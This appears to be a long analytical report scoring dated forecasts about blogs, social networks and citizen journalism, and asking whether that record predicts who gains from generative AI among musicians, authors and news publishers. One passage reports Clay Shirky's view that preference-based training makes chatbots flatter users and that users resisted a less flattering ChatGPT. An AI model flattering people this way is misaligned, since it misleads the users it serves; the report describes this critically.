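Self-publishing has the weakest data, because Amazon, which sells most self-published e-books, doesn't publish what authors earn. The Alliance of Independent Authors, a trade body, surveyed self-published authors who spent at least half their working time on writing and publishing, and found that they earned a median of $12,749 from that work in 2022. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, found that full-time authors of all kinds earned a median of $10,000 from their books that year. Neither amount is enough to live on. The surveys can't show whether self-publishing pays better than traditional publishing, because they reached different people and authors who had given up were unlikely to answer either one.

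The companies also set the terms. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous year. Amazon pays authors 70 per cent of an e-book's price within a price range it chooses, and 35 per cent outside it. Musicians and authors gained much more access to the market than news publishers and somewhat more income, but they have about as little control over the terms.

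### Why audiences gained more than the typical maker

Listeners benefit mainly from the best new songs, and millions of them can enjoy the same one. The typical musician's income depends on the typical song, which few people hear. If ten times as many people record songs, the best songs will probably be better, but the typical song will get less listening time.

Cheap entry also lowers the income of the last person to enter. When recording was expensive, a song was worth releasing only if it was likely to earn a fair amount. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the first-year recording revenue needed to justify a release fell from about $1,800 to $19. It now makes sense to release songs that are expected to earn almost nothing, and many people would release them without being paid.

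### Songs and council reports

Aguiar and Waldfogel found that on average only 18 per cent of a song's lifetime sales revenue comes in the calendar year of its release. By contrast, a report on last night's council meeting is worth most the next morning and very little a month later. Copyright protects a song but not the fact that the council voted to close a library, so any other outlet can report the vote within minutes.

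Musicians can also combine small audiences across the world. Spotify says that two years after their debut, artists on average get more than half their royalties from abroad. But hardly anyone outside the retired teacher's town of 30,000 will ever want her report.

People also pay for music. After a long fall, the recording industry's worldwide revenue reached $29.6 billion in 2024, according to its trade body, IFPI. That is more than in 1999, without adjusting for inflation, and much of it came from subscriptions to services like Spotify. Newspapers' advertising revenue never recovered in that way. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that only 18 per cent of people in 20 mostly rich countries paid for any online news. Some kinds of news, such as financial and national news, have paying readers, but local political news has few.

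Waldfogel's argument also works less well for local reporting. When more people make music, fans gain if one unknown band in a thousand turns out to be brilliant, wherever it comes from. But residents need someone to cover their own council every month, and more amateur reporters help them only if one is local and willing to do the job.

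## How did the dated forecasts turn out?

People who dated their forecasts were mostly right about who would be able to publish, but mostly too optimistic about who would reach an audience. Few of them predicted who would be paid or who would set the terms. Sceptics predicted the financial effects better than optimists did, but they were no better at predicting when things would happen.

Unlike Rosen's manifesto, which can't fail because it gave no date, a dated forecast can turn out wrong. But someone can win a bet on a forecast's wording and still be wrong about the idea behind it. Each forecast therefore needs two scores, one for whether its wording was true when it fell due and one for whether its idea holds in 2026.

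### Blogs against the New York Times

In 2002 Dave Winer, a software developer and one of the earliest bloggers, bet Martin Nisenholtz, who ran the New York Times's digital business, that blogs would rank above the Times's website in Google searches on the top five news stories of 2007. The $2,000 stake would go to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, held the money, and the two men let it decide who won.

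The bettors had defined almost none of their terms, so the Long Now Foundation had to choose a list of top stories, and it used one that Associated Press journalists had voted for. It also had to decide what a blog was, when to search, and whether the International Herald Tribune, which the Times owned, counted as the Times. It ruled for Winer by four stories to one. The table shows the Google positions it found, where 1 is the top result.

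| Story | New York Times | Best blog | Best commercial outlet | Best page by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech killings | 26 | 10 | 2 (USA Today) | 1 (Wikipedia) |
| Mortgage crisis | 2 | 10 | 2 (New York Times) | 1 (Wikipedia) |
| Iraq war | 24 | 5 | 3 (CNN) | 1 (Wikipedia) |
| Oil prices | 172 | 38 | 1 (Bloomberg) | 38 (a blog) |
| Chinese exports | 57 | 3 | 1 (China Today) | 3 (a blog) |

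A commercial news outlet ranked above the best blog on all five stories, and Wikipedia came first on three, so the result depended heavily on the scoring rule. The Times had an average position of 56 and the best blogs 13, which favours Winer. But the best commercial outlets averaged 1.8 and the best pages by users 8.8, so professionals would easily have beaten amateurs in a bet scored by average position. Amateurs would have won that bet by three to two if it had been scored by the number of stories on which each side ranked higher.

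For *Long Bet Winner*, Cadenhead (2007) ran the searches himself in December 2007, before the official ruling, and found blogs winning by only three stories to two. He found the Times ahead of the blogs on oil prices, 15th to 42nd, whereas the foundation found the Times far behind. Wikipedia ranked above both on four of his five stories. The two sides were also hard to tell apart, since the Times's highest-ranked page on Virginia Tech was a post on one of its own blogs, and the highest-ranked blog on two stories was BloggingStocks, a commercial site owned by AOL.

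*Blogs vs. New York Times* (Rose, 2007) collected the first reactions. Paul Boutin, a journalist who had helped to set up the bet, said Wikipedia had won. Winer wrote that it was fun to speculate, but that the foundation should decide, in consultation with search experts.

Winer's underlying idea was that by 2007 "informed people will look to amateurs they trust for the information they want". In 2026 that describes a large minority. About a quarter of people in the Reuters Institute's survey get information from news creators each week, though few rely on them for most of their news. Nisenholtz expected professionals to remain the authoritative source. The amateurs who beat both bettors wrote for Wikipedia, which requires them to cite published sources, so professionals still supplied the facts, as he expected, but he was wrong about where people would read them.

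Search rankings were a poor test of either idea because they show what Google's formula ranks highly, which may differ from what informed people trust. One of Cadenhead's readers pointed to a press report that Google had deliberately raised Wikipedia's position. If so, Google's decision affected the result as much as anything bloggers or reporters did.

### Half of the news by 2021

The publisher's page for *We Media*, the 2003 report by Bowman and Willis, repeats a claim by unnamed "media futurists" that by 2021 citizens would produce 50 per cent of the news "peer-to-peer", or for one another. The page also says the report "accurately forecast" the rise of citizen journalism. The report itself was more cautious, saying it was difficult to predict how far the internet would change mainstream media.

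Whether the 50 per cent claim came true depends on what one counts. If every public post about news counts, citizens passed the mark long ago. Pew's 2025 survey implies that about 68 million American adults post, share or comment on news in a given week. Even if each did so only once, and each of the country's about 42,000 journalists produced five stories, citizens would account for more than 99 per cent of the week's items.

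The share is much lower if only new facts count. New media outlets supplied only about 4 per cent of the items with new information in the Baltimore study, and nothing since suggests that the share is near half. Counting the time people spend would probably give a figure somewhere in between, which would depend on whether a former television anchor with a YouTube channel counts as a citizen. The futurists gave a number and a date but never specified what they were measuring.

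Bowman and Willis made a better forecast in about 2005, when they wrote in *The Future Is Here, But Do News Media Companies See It*, published in Nieman Reports, that most citizens didn't want to be journalists but did want to contribute in small ways. They quoted Clyde Bentley, a journalism professor, who said reporters go to council meetings they don't much care about, while citizens write about their passions. That explains quite well why Backfence ran short of neighbourhood news.

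They also expected more of the value to go to whoever built the infrastructure for participation, and gave Google and eBay as examples. They were right, but they meant it as advice to media companies, very few of which built such infrastructure.

They also predicted that some media companies would start paying for the best contributions from citizens. This happened on a small scale, though mostly through non-profits. Kennedy (2024), in *Dan Gillmor's next project*, describes the Documenters project, which pays members of the public to cover public meetings, and calls such payment "a key ingredient" missing from the original notion of citizen journalism.

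### What 1,286 experts expected of 2014

*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people to a survey about the internet. In the autumn of 2004, the Pew Internet Project and Elon University emailed invitations to a list of technology experts and asked them to pass the invitation on to colleagues and friends. About half of the respondents had been online since before 1993. The percentages describe only the respondents, because they chose to take part and were interested enough in the internet to complete a long questionnaire about it.

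Respondents rated how much the internet would change eleven institutions over ten years, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10 (radical change). News and publishing came first with an average of 8.46, and a third of respondents gave it a 10. Music, literature, film and the other arts came sixth with 7.18, and religion last with 4.69.

The experts were right to expect great change in news, since by 2014 American newspapers had less than half their 2005 advertising revenue. But their ratings didn't measure who would gain, so an optimist who expected a million citizen reporters and a pessimist who expected closures would both have answered 10.

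The survey's other predictions had the opposite problem, because they packed several claims into one statement. One was that fast networks would bring an age of creativity, that people would use the internet to make more music, art and literature, and that a large body of independent work would circulate freely and "command widespread attention from the public". Of respondents, 54 per cent agreed, 18 per cent disagreed, 9 per cent challenged the prediction and 20 per cent skipped it.

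Yet Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* reports that when the experts explained their answers, they almost universally derided the part about widespread attention. Some had evidently agreed with the beginning of the statement and ignored the end. Someone who thinks each of three independent claims is 80 per cent likely should give only a 51 per cent chance to all three together, so majority agreement with the whole statement need not mean much confidence in it. The report's introduction acknowledges that some experts agreed with one part of a prediction but not another. One respondent complained that the statements usually took the form that A would cause B, which would cause C, and asked what to do if A and B seemed likely but C did not.

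The comments published in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* are better forecasts than the percentages. Benjamin Compaine, a communications policy expert, expected independent works to fare like self-published books, of which "a few get attention" while most stay obscure. Peter Eckart, who worked for a Chicago charity, thought independent work as a whole would attract wide attention but few individual works would. An anonymous respondent cited Zipf's law, the simplest power law. All three distinguished entering the market from getting attention, and by 2014 the figures for music, books and video matched their forecasts.

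Elon University announced in a press release that 54 per cent of the experts expected a new age of creativity in which people would collaborate and share their work, but it left out the claim about public attention. The omission turned a doubtful forecast about who would be heard into a fairly safe one about who could publish.

On politics, 32 per cent agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out views that challenged their own, and that this would polarise debate and make consensus difficult or impossible. The 37 per cent who disagreed were closer to right about the filtering. A Reuters Institute review in 2022 found estimates that only 6 to 8 per cent of the British public lived in partisan online echo chambers. American politics did become more polarised, but not for the reason the statement gave. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017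 that polarisation had grown most among older people, who used the internet least.

James Brancheau, a media analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote the most accurate forecast of who would be paid. He expected profits to go to "a new breed of 'digital media titans'" that might come from outside the media business and would be more aggressive than the existing companies. At the time, Facebook was less than a year old and open only to students. He named Google and Starbucks as likely winners and was right about Google.

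Others assumed that people who gained readers would also earn money. In answers that Elon University published, William Pickett, a historian, thought artists and writers would have steadily more chances "to find an audience and thus a livelihood". Most people who found an audience online have not made a living from it. Janice Castro, who ran graduate journalism programmes at Northwestern University, doubted that most citizens were "that interested in being news providers and reporters". She was already right well before the volunteer newsrooms closed.

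### Carr against Benkler

In July 2006 the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis offered to pay the top contributors to Digg, a site where unpaid users chose the day's most interesting links. Nicholas Carr suggested on his blog that such people had worked for nothing only because a market for their labour had not yet formed. Benkler replied that payment would spoil the arrangement, since it would turn some contributors into professionals and make everyone else feel like "suckers".

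Benkler proposed that one to three judges look at the most influential sites in some major category on 1 August 2008 and decide whether they ran on peer production or on payment. He predicted that "the major systems will be primarily peer-based". He and Nicholas Carr later moved the date to 2011, but they never appointed any judges.

Carr (2012) claimed in *Pay up, Yochai Benkler* that he had won their bet. He argued that companies with paid staff now produced the most popular blogs, and that television networks and record labels made the most popular YouTube videos. He added that celebrities and journalists used Twitter and Facebook to promote their careers, and that both networks were run for profit. He conceded that Benkler was right about Wikipedia and photography, but thought unpaid production was turning into "a sideshow", like amateur radio.

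Benkler (2012), in *Carr-Benkler wager revisited*, thought he had won by a wide margin. Reddit, another site run on volunteers' links, had overtaken Digg, and Calacanis's paid alternative had not. TripAdvisor, with its unpaid reviews, drew far more visitors than Lonely Planet's professional guides. He also classified the twenty most visited sites in the United States, counting ten for himself, three for Carr and seven, mainly search engines and portals, for neither.

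| Benkler's verdict | Sites |
|---|---|
| For Benkler (10) | Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia, Twitter, Craigslist, LinkedIn, Blogspot, Pinterest, Tumblr, t.co |
| For Carr (3) | Amazon, eBay, ESPN |
| Neutral (7) | Google, Yahoo, Windows Live, MSN, Go, Bing, PayPal |

This count is generous to Benkler. He counted Twitter twice, because t.co is the address Twitter uses to shorten links. Yahoo, MSN and Disney's Go all carried a lot of professional material and could reasonably go to Carr. With those changes the score becomes nine to six, still a win for Benkler. The result looks different if the question is who owned the sites and kept the profits, because companies ran all of his ten except Wikipedia.

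The two men were answering different questions. Benkler asked why most contributors took part, and on Facebook they did so to be with their friends. Carr asked who made the most popular items and who made money from them. The bet was worded in terms of how the sites worked, which favours Benkler in 2011, but Carr was closer to right about income and control.

Since then, the evidence on payment has shifted further in Carr's favour. YouTube, TikTok and X all pay some of the people who post on them, and in 2025 YouTube said it had paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion in four years. Benkler had expected paid and unpaid contributors to mix badly, but on YouTube millions of people who earn nothing have kept uploading alongside the few who earn a good living.

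Carr's forecast that amateurs would be a "sideshow" has held up less well. He expected established media companies to dominate, but many of the biggest accounts on YouTube and TikTok belong to individuals who began with a camera at home. Many of them now employ staff, so Carr could say they are no longer amateurs, but a forecast that stops counting people as amateurs once they succeed can't fail. A fairer test is whether outsiders could reach the top, and some did. Carr's description does fit the typical video, which hardly anyone sees.

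Benkler later put more weight on control, arguing in a 2016 essay, *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power*, that smartphones, app stores, cloud services and the collection of personal data had given a small number of companies new points of control over an internet that had once spread power widely. He didn't concede the bet, and he didn't have to, because its terms didn't cover who would own the platforms.

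Rosen also moved some way from his early optimism, as the 2025 podcast on the revolution that "wasn't" suggests. He had tried to put his ideas into practice in 2007 with Assignment Zero, a project with the magazine Wired in which volunteers reported on a subject together. Few of the many volunteers who signed up finished their work.

### What three writers expected of 2020

Shirky made another forecast in 2012 with the media scholar C. W. Anderson and Tow Center director Emily Bell. Their report *Post-Industrial Journalism* included a sketch of American news in 2020, and six of its claims are specific enough to check.

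They expected more people to get more news from more sources. The number of sources rose, but Americans' interest in news fell, even though the pandemic made 2020 a busy year for news. Pew surveys found that the share who followed the news all or most of the time dropped from 51 per cent in 2016 to 38 per cent in 2022.

One forecast was that fewer news organisations would try to cover everything. Many specialist outlets started, and many general newspapers shrank. But The New York Times, the most successful American newspaper, broadened what it offered. It added games, recipes and shopping advice to its news, and in 2022 it bought a sports site.

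The forecast that non-profit newsrooms would multiply was correct. The Institute for Nonprofit News, a trade association, began with 27 members in 2009 and had more than 250 by 2020. But its members' combined revenue was about $400 million in 2021, roughly 1 per cent of the fall in newspapers' annual advertising revenue since 2005.

They predicted that the press would lose much of its power to decide what the public talked about as one large audience split into many overlapping ones. The audience did split, but the press kept more of its influence than they predicted. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following days, the extra discussion of those subjects on Twitter added up to about 63 per cent of a normal day's volume.

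They also expected the gap between the best and worst news to widen. That is probably true, but there is no agreed measure of quality to test it.

Finally, they thought journalism would get worse before it got better, and markedly worse in small and medium-sized cities. They were right that it would get worse, as the number of counties without any local news source shows. But it had not improved by 2020, and it still hasn't in 2026.

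These forecasts did better than the earlier ones, partly because they were easier to make. By 2012 newspapers had already lost more than half of their advertising revenue, and the writers only had to recognize that it wasn't coming back. They said much less about how platforms would set the terms. Bell made up for this in a 2016 essay titled "Facebook Is Eating the World."

### A film about 2014

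In 2004, two young journalists, Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson, put online *EPIC 2014*, an eight-minute film presented as a history of the media told from the year 2014. In the film, Google and Amazon have merged into Googlezon, whose software writes a version of the news for each reader by taking facts and sentences from other people's articles. The New York Times sues, loses, and leaves the internet to become a printed newsletter for "the elite and the elderly", as Press Gazette recounted.

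None of the dated events happened. Google and Amazon remained rivals, and the Times was thriving online by 2014. C4SS, an anarchist think tank's blog, cited a writer who called the film 80 per cent incorrect, and agreed with the writer that its broad themes had held up. In the film, everyone contributes to the news in some way. That is too strong, since fewer than a quarter of people in the Reuters Institute's 2023 survey posted or commented on news. A few people in the film also earn a tiny share of the advertising money, which describes YouTube quite well.

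The film's software that rewrites other people's reporting looked far-fetched for well over a decade. The Times sued over something like it in December 2023, but the defendants were OpenAI and Microsoft. Taken literally, the film's forecasts were almost all wrong. It still outlined who would set the terms better than most of the experts in the Pew survey did, though it is easy to be impressed by the one scene that resembles the present and forget the others.

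### Pessimists with dates

Nisenholtz lost his bet, and Keen gave no date for his warning about amateurs. The boldest dated forecast from a pessimist was a timeline that the Australian futurist Ross Dawson published in October 2010. It gave the year when newspapers "in their then-current form" would become insignificant in each country, starting with the United States in 2017. Publications in more than 30 countries covered it.

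In *About getting predictions wrong as a futurist*, Dawson calls the American date "demonstrably wrong". American papers still took in more than $21 billion in 2022. He says that he doesn't believe in predictions, because they are almost always wrong, and that he made this one to provoke news executives into acting. That is reasonable for a consultant, but a date chosen to provoke isn't a best guess and tends to be too early.

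Dawson and the Pew respondent who expected a "slow death" for newspapers both got the direction right. Pessimists did well whenever they predicted that an existing decline would continue, but they misjudged its speed and underestimated how long readers would keep paying after advertisers had left.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The table scores each forecast on the four questions. A dash means that the forecaster made no claim.

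| Forecast and date due | Who can publish | Who is heard | Who is paid | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winer's bet, 2007 | – | Won on the wording; half right as an idea | – | – |
| Citizens make half the news, 2021 | Right if every post counts | Can't be scored | – | – |
| Experts on creativity, 2014 | Right | Right for a few works, wrong for most | – | – |
| Brancheau's "titans", 2014 | – | – | Right | Right |
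| Benkler's bet, 2011 | Right | Right about sites | Right in 2011, mostly wrong by 2026 | – |
| Carr's side of the bet, 2011 | – | Half right | Right | Right |
| *Post-Industrial Journalism*, 2020 | Right | Mostly right | Right | Mostly missing |
| *EPIC 2014* | Too strong | Right in outline | Right in outline | Right in outline, wrong company |
| Dawson's timeline, 2017 | – | Wrong date | Wrong date | – |

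The most common mistake was to predict that new people would enter the field and assume, without separate evidence, that attention and income would follow. Pickett's phrase "and thus a livelihood" makes this assumption explicit, and the survey's statement about creativity similarly assumes that more work will bring more attention.

Forecasters also tended to leave out the intermediary companies. Benkler had thought harder about control than the other optimists, but even his bet treated Facebook as a place where friends met rather than as a company that could change the rules. Gillmor came closer in one sentence of his answer to the Pew survey. He expected old intermediaries to be in danger and new ones to emerge, but he didn't say what the new ones would charge.

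The forecasts also used terms that nobody had clearly defined, namely "blog", "the news", "influential" and "peer production". In each case, the two sides began arguing over definitions only after the date had passed, when both knew which definition would help them. Carr and Benkler each judged the outcome in his own favor. The publisher of *We Media* similarly judged its own forecast accurate.

Even a clear measure can disappear or change. Benkler ranked sites with figures from Alexa, an Amazon service that estimated web traffic. Amazon closed it in 2022, so nobody can repeat his count on the same basis. Google has rebuilt its rankings so often since 2007 that repeating Winer's searches would test something else.

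People were much better at predicting what kind of company would win than which one. In 2005, Rupert Murdoch told American newspaper editors that they had been "remarkably, unaccountably complacent" about the internet, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Future Forecasting* (2025). He was right about young readers, but that year he bought MySpace, then the leading social network, for $580 million, and in 2011 he sold it for about $35 million. Digg, the site Carr and Benkler first argued about, sold for around $500,000 in 2012.

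Forecasting further ahead made all of this harder. Before the Huffington Post opened in 2005, its co-founder Jonah Peretti drew its expected traffic on a whiteboard, with a spike in the first week, a fall almost to zero, a plateau and then a slow climb. Columbia Journalism Review reports that he was nearly right. He was forecasting one number for one site, and he had spent years watching how things spread online. He would also know within weeks if he was wrong, whereas his later bet on social networks at BuzzFeed took years to fail.

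## Is generative AI enough like social networks for the record to apply?

The record of social networks is most useful for forecasting whose work finds an audience. People who make songs, videos or articles with AI still mostly need YouTube, Spotify, TikTok or a search engine to reach listeners, viewers and readers, so the evidence about those services applies directly to their work. The record is less useful for forecasting who gets paid and who sets the terms, because social networks distributed other people's work, while AI companies sell systems that produce the work. The companies trained those systems on work by the people they now compete with.

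### What AI companies promise

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched Sora, an app for generating short videos and sharing them in a feed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the launch post and then in *Sora update #1* that creativity could be about to go through a "Cambrian explosion", like the sudden spread of animal forms half a billion years ago. He also wrote that the playing field suddenly felt open and that art and entertainment could get much better. The possible explosion he describes is about who can publish. Better art would benefit audiences, but that wouldn't determine who gains from making it.

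Three days after the launch, Altman wrote that users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them "for very small audiences", and that the company would somehow have to make money from this. He proposed sharing revenue with the owners of characters that people put in their videos, but did not propose paying the people who made the videos.

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen by 45 per cent by January, and in March 2026 OpenAI said it would close the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, but that deal ended before any money changed hands. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport had seen a problem with the costs, since a $20 monthly subscription bought up to 50 low-resolution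 videos, or 40 cents each, while TikTok was free and paid some of its users. We can infer little about AI video in general from Sora's closure, because other video generators are still running, but cheap video creation did not give OpenAI a lasting social network.

Mikey Shulman runs Suno, a service that generates whole songs from a written request. In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he said that 90 per cent of Suno's daily users make something, mostly with no plan to take it anywhere else. He compared this to cooking at home, which people enjoy even though a restaurant would make better food. If he is right, small audiences won't disappoint most of these users. But he also expects new stars, and pointed to users who have had chart hits or signed record deals. That claim is about attention and income, where a power law would produce a few such cases anyway.

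A Google report on generative media credits Victor Riparbelli, co-founder of the AI video company Synthesia, with seeing that computers could "democratize media creation", a claim only about who can make media. Music In Africa's *YouTube CEO outlines 2026 priorities, focus on AI content, creator innovation* quotes YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, who also made a claim about control, on creators who "hold the keys to their own production". According to YouTube, more than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December 2025. The people who run those channels may control how they make a video, but YouTube still controls how videos are ranked and how the advertising money is divided.

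In an earlier post, Altman expected many more people to make art, but thought experts who adopted the new tools would "probably still be much better than novices." If so, AI could bring many more people into art without much changing who is at the top.

In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Shuwei Fang argues that millions of people can already get a town budget but few can make sense of it, and that AI could explain it to each of them. She also thinks AI will make it possible to cover subjects that were too expensive to staff. But she expects the money to go to premium brands and very large suppliers of cheap information, leaving little for the publishers in between.

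### Where the earlier optimists stand now

Clay Shirky, who now oversees AI and technology in education at New York University, is more worried about chatbots than he was about blogs. He explained why on a 2025 panel, transcribed in The UnPopulist as *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* AI companies show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the system to give more answers like the preferred one. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training makes the systems flatter them. When OpenAI released a less flattering version of ChatGPT, he said, users objected so strongly that the company promised within 72 hours to bring the old one back.

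In 2003 Shirky defended the inequality among blogs partly because it came from many people's free choices. He now complains that chatbot companies have followed people's choices too closely. He expects worse when groups start sharing an AI assistant, because the company will have an incentive to hide disagreements within the group. He wants non-profits and governments to counter that incentive.

Sunstein feared that people would each read news tailored to them alone. Studies of social media have mostly not found this, but it could still happen with chatbots, because a person talking to a chatbot doesn't see posts by other people, some of whom disagree, as they would on Facebook.

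Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and early enthusiast for blogs and links, is still optimistic about new media. In *APIs for news*, he argues that journalists have a duty to be present in AI because people will increasingly look for information there. He cites a study in which reputable news sites blocked an average of 15.5 AI programs from reading their pages, while sites that spread misinformation blocked fewer than one. He worries that this leaves AI systems to learn from propagandists and marketers.

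Jarvis's advice is similar to what publishers heard about Facebook, and it has the same weakness. Appearing in a chatbot's answer may inform the public, but it doesn't pay the reporter, and chatbots send publishers far fewer readers than search engines do. In The Decoder's *AI companies' media deals are "pure lobbying," argues journalism professor Jeff Jarvis*, he also says that technology companies sign licensing deals with large publishers to buy their silence on lawsuits and legislation, and that the deals shut out smaller publications.

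Jay Rosen, who once wrote a manifesto on behalf of the whole former audience, has moved furthest from his early optimism. Bell and Chaplin introduce his account of how the internet, a supposed technology of liberation, became a means of surveillance and of profit for a few companies. In *For Jay Rosen, American Press Needs to Become More Pro-Democracy* (Journal of Political Inquiry, 2026), an interview about the press that does not mention AI, he expects that the rich and powerful will always find ways to stay informed but doubts that the wider public will. He also thinks each successful digital news site has found a solution that works only for itself.

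### The published comparisons

Several writers have argued that social media's history should guide policy on AI. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders name five features through which social media did harm: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving) and monopoly. They argue that AI has all five and that governments still have time to act through competition law, rules that let people take their data elsewhere, and publicly owned AI.

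The advertising premise has held up well. The essay warned that companies would put adverts into chatbot conversations, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. The lock-in premise is weaker. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a chatbot doesn't become more useful to someone when their friends join. Replacing a chatbot that has learned a person's habits would be annoying, but not nearly as hard as leaving a social network. A few companies may still end up controlling AI, but if so, the cost of building the best models will probably be a bigger reason than lock-in.

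Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that Americans got four choices wrong with social media and now face them again with AI. Courts and regulators must decide whether existing law applies to AI, Congress must decide whether to protect personal data, states must decide whether to tax the companies for the harm they cause, and users must decide which products to adopt.

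Their argument assumes that different choices would have produced a much better result. That is only partly true of news income. Newspapers lost much of their advertising to free classified sites, and a privacy law wouldn't have brought it back. A tax on platforms could have paid for some reporting, so it is the one of the four choices most relevant to who gets paid.

Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, argue that governments made three mistakes with social media. Governments treated innovation as the guiding principle, trusted companies to regulate themselves and created no dedicated regulator. Napoli and Adi think all three lessons apply to AI and that the stakes may be higher. A former policy lead at Twitter and Meta similarly wrote in Fortune (2025) that governments that wait until a technology is everywhere have already lost control of it. But early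 action doesn't guarantee a good result, since Canada's law on payment for news led Meta to remove news altogether.

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel 2024) makes the most systematic comparison. Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, compares chatbots and social networks on 21 features and finds that they match on 12. Both record what people do, learn their preferences, make decisions in ways users can't see and control what material appears. They differ on the other nine. For example, people talk to a chatbot itself but use a social network to connect with one another. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the differences are mostly of degree.

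Her conclusion is reasonable for her subject, which is how companies control harmful or biased material. But none of the 21 features concerns who made the material or who earns money from it, and forecasts about journalists and musicians depend on both. The count also gives every feature the same weight, so a chatbot's ability to do many kinds of work counts for no more than the absence of an endless feed.

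The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024) that if governments treat AI as wholly new, they may repeat the mistakes that left social media and search engines unregulated for decades.

### What the two have in common

Social networks and generative AI both made something much cheaper. Altman wrote in 2025 that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs 10 cents today would cost a tenth of a cent in two years. The evidence for this fall is as good as the evidence that blogs made publishing cheap.

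With generative AI, as with social networks, a few companies stand between the people who make news and creative work and their audiences. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, a 2026 speech to publishers, Sulzberger puts the combined value of the six leading AI companies at $11 trillion. Even successful AI start-ups feel pressure from larger companies. Shulman said Suno's models were better than Google's, but that Google could outspend his company and would probably catch up.

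Social networks and generative AI also both began with free or cheap access, which helped people form habits before they knew what the terms would be. Sora lasted only about six months, but in that time Altman went from celebrating creativity in his posts to asking who would pay for it. In a Nieman Lab prediction for 2026, the journalist Sipho Kings says he thinks newsrooms are repeating the mistake they made with platforms, with big Western publishers signing secret deals and many others using AI to replace journalists.

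The law was less unsettled for social networks than it is for generative AI. Shulman told WBUR (2026) that technology often evolves faster than the law, and people used to say the same of social networks, but Congress had largely settled the law in the platforms' favour before Facebook existed. A 1996 law, known as Section 230, shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and a 1998 law protects them from many copyright claims if they remove infringing material when asked.

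AI companies have less obvious legal protection than social networks, because their own systems write the answers. Sanders and Schneier point to Air Canada, which had to honour a promise its customer service chatbot made. They also call the early court rulings on AI and copyright mixed. Judges could still give authors and publishers more power over AI companies than they ever had over Facebook.

### Where they differ

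The table gives the likely direction of each difference compared with social networks. A dash means little or no direct effect.

| Difference | Who can publish | Who is heard | Who is paid | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the work | More people | More competition for each listener or reader | Less for routine commissions | – |
| AI learns from its competitors' work | – | – | Less for makers unless they win licences | AI companies gain unless courts side with makers |
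| AI answers without sending readers on | – | Sources lose readers | Publishers lose | AI companies gain |
| Users pay the AI company | Fewer people, where free access is limited | – | AI companies gain, and makers might get a share | Users gain slightly |
| Anyone can run open-weight models | More people | – | Licences become harder to enforce | Users gain |

Social networks let people reach an audience for free, but someone still had to write the post or play the song. Hypebot, a music industry site, compares file-sharing, which changed how music spread, with generative AI, which takes part in composing it. The retired teacher could now give an AI system a recording of the council meeting and get a readable report in minutes. Sulzberger's claim that AI products can't do original reporting is right about persuading a nervous official to talk, but too strong for work with public documents.

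More creators will compete for much the same number of hours of attention. If each creator's audience is proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank, going from 100,000 creators to a million would cut the middle-ranked creator's share of a million hours from nearly two hours to about eight minutes. Facebook competed with newspapers for advertisers but didn't write articles. AI could also take paid work directly, for example when a shop generates its own jingle instead of hiring a composer.

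AI companies have also built their systems partly from the work of people whose income they threaten. Sulzberger estimates that less than half of one per cent of private American investment in AI goes to those who supply the material. That investment was nearly $350 billion in 2025, so the suppliers would have received under $1.75 billion. He bases the estimate on the few deals whose size is public, and he has a stake in the question because his newspaper is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity.

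This difference may also help some makers. Craigslist took newspapers' advertisers without copying anything, so papers had no legal claim against it. Publishers and musicians can now sue for copyright infringement, and Suno settled and formed a partnership with Warner, one of the three major record companies. But the New York Times has spent more than $20 million on its case in two and a half years, which a weekly paper can't afford.

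Jarvis thinks publishers will lose the argument over training in any case. He points to a judge's 2025 ruling that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. He notes that if Anthropic had bought one copy of each book, authors would have earned a royalty on a single sale.

He also argues that AI companies no longer need news because they can train models on artificial text. That may be true of training, but to answer a question about last night's council vote, a chatbot has to get the result from someone who found it out. Publishers of new facts may therefore have more bargaining power than publishers of old articles, if they can stop others from repeating the facts for free.

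Fang and Sulzberger both argue that AI's treatment of those facts means it is not just another platform. Facebook ranked an article and showed a link to it. An AI system takes a sentence or two from the article, or only its meaning, and writes an answer that may leave the reader no need to visit the article. Dodds, Zamith and Lewis (2025) likewise argue in *The AI turn in journalism* that the journalist's own words may never reach the audience. They expect the lost visits to be worth more than what publishers earn from licences.

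Even Facebook's Instant Articles carried their publishers' names and appeared only because publishers chose to supply them. But if a chatbot uses the retired teacher's report, her facts could reach more people than her blog did without any of them learning that she exists.

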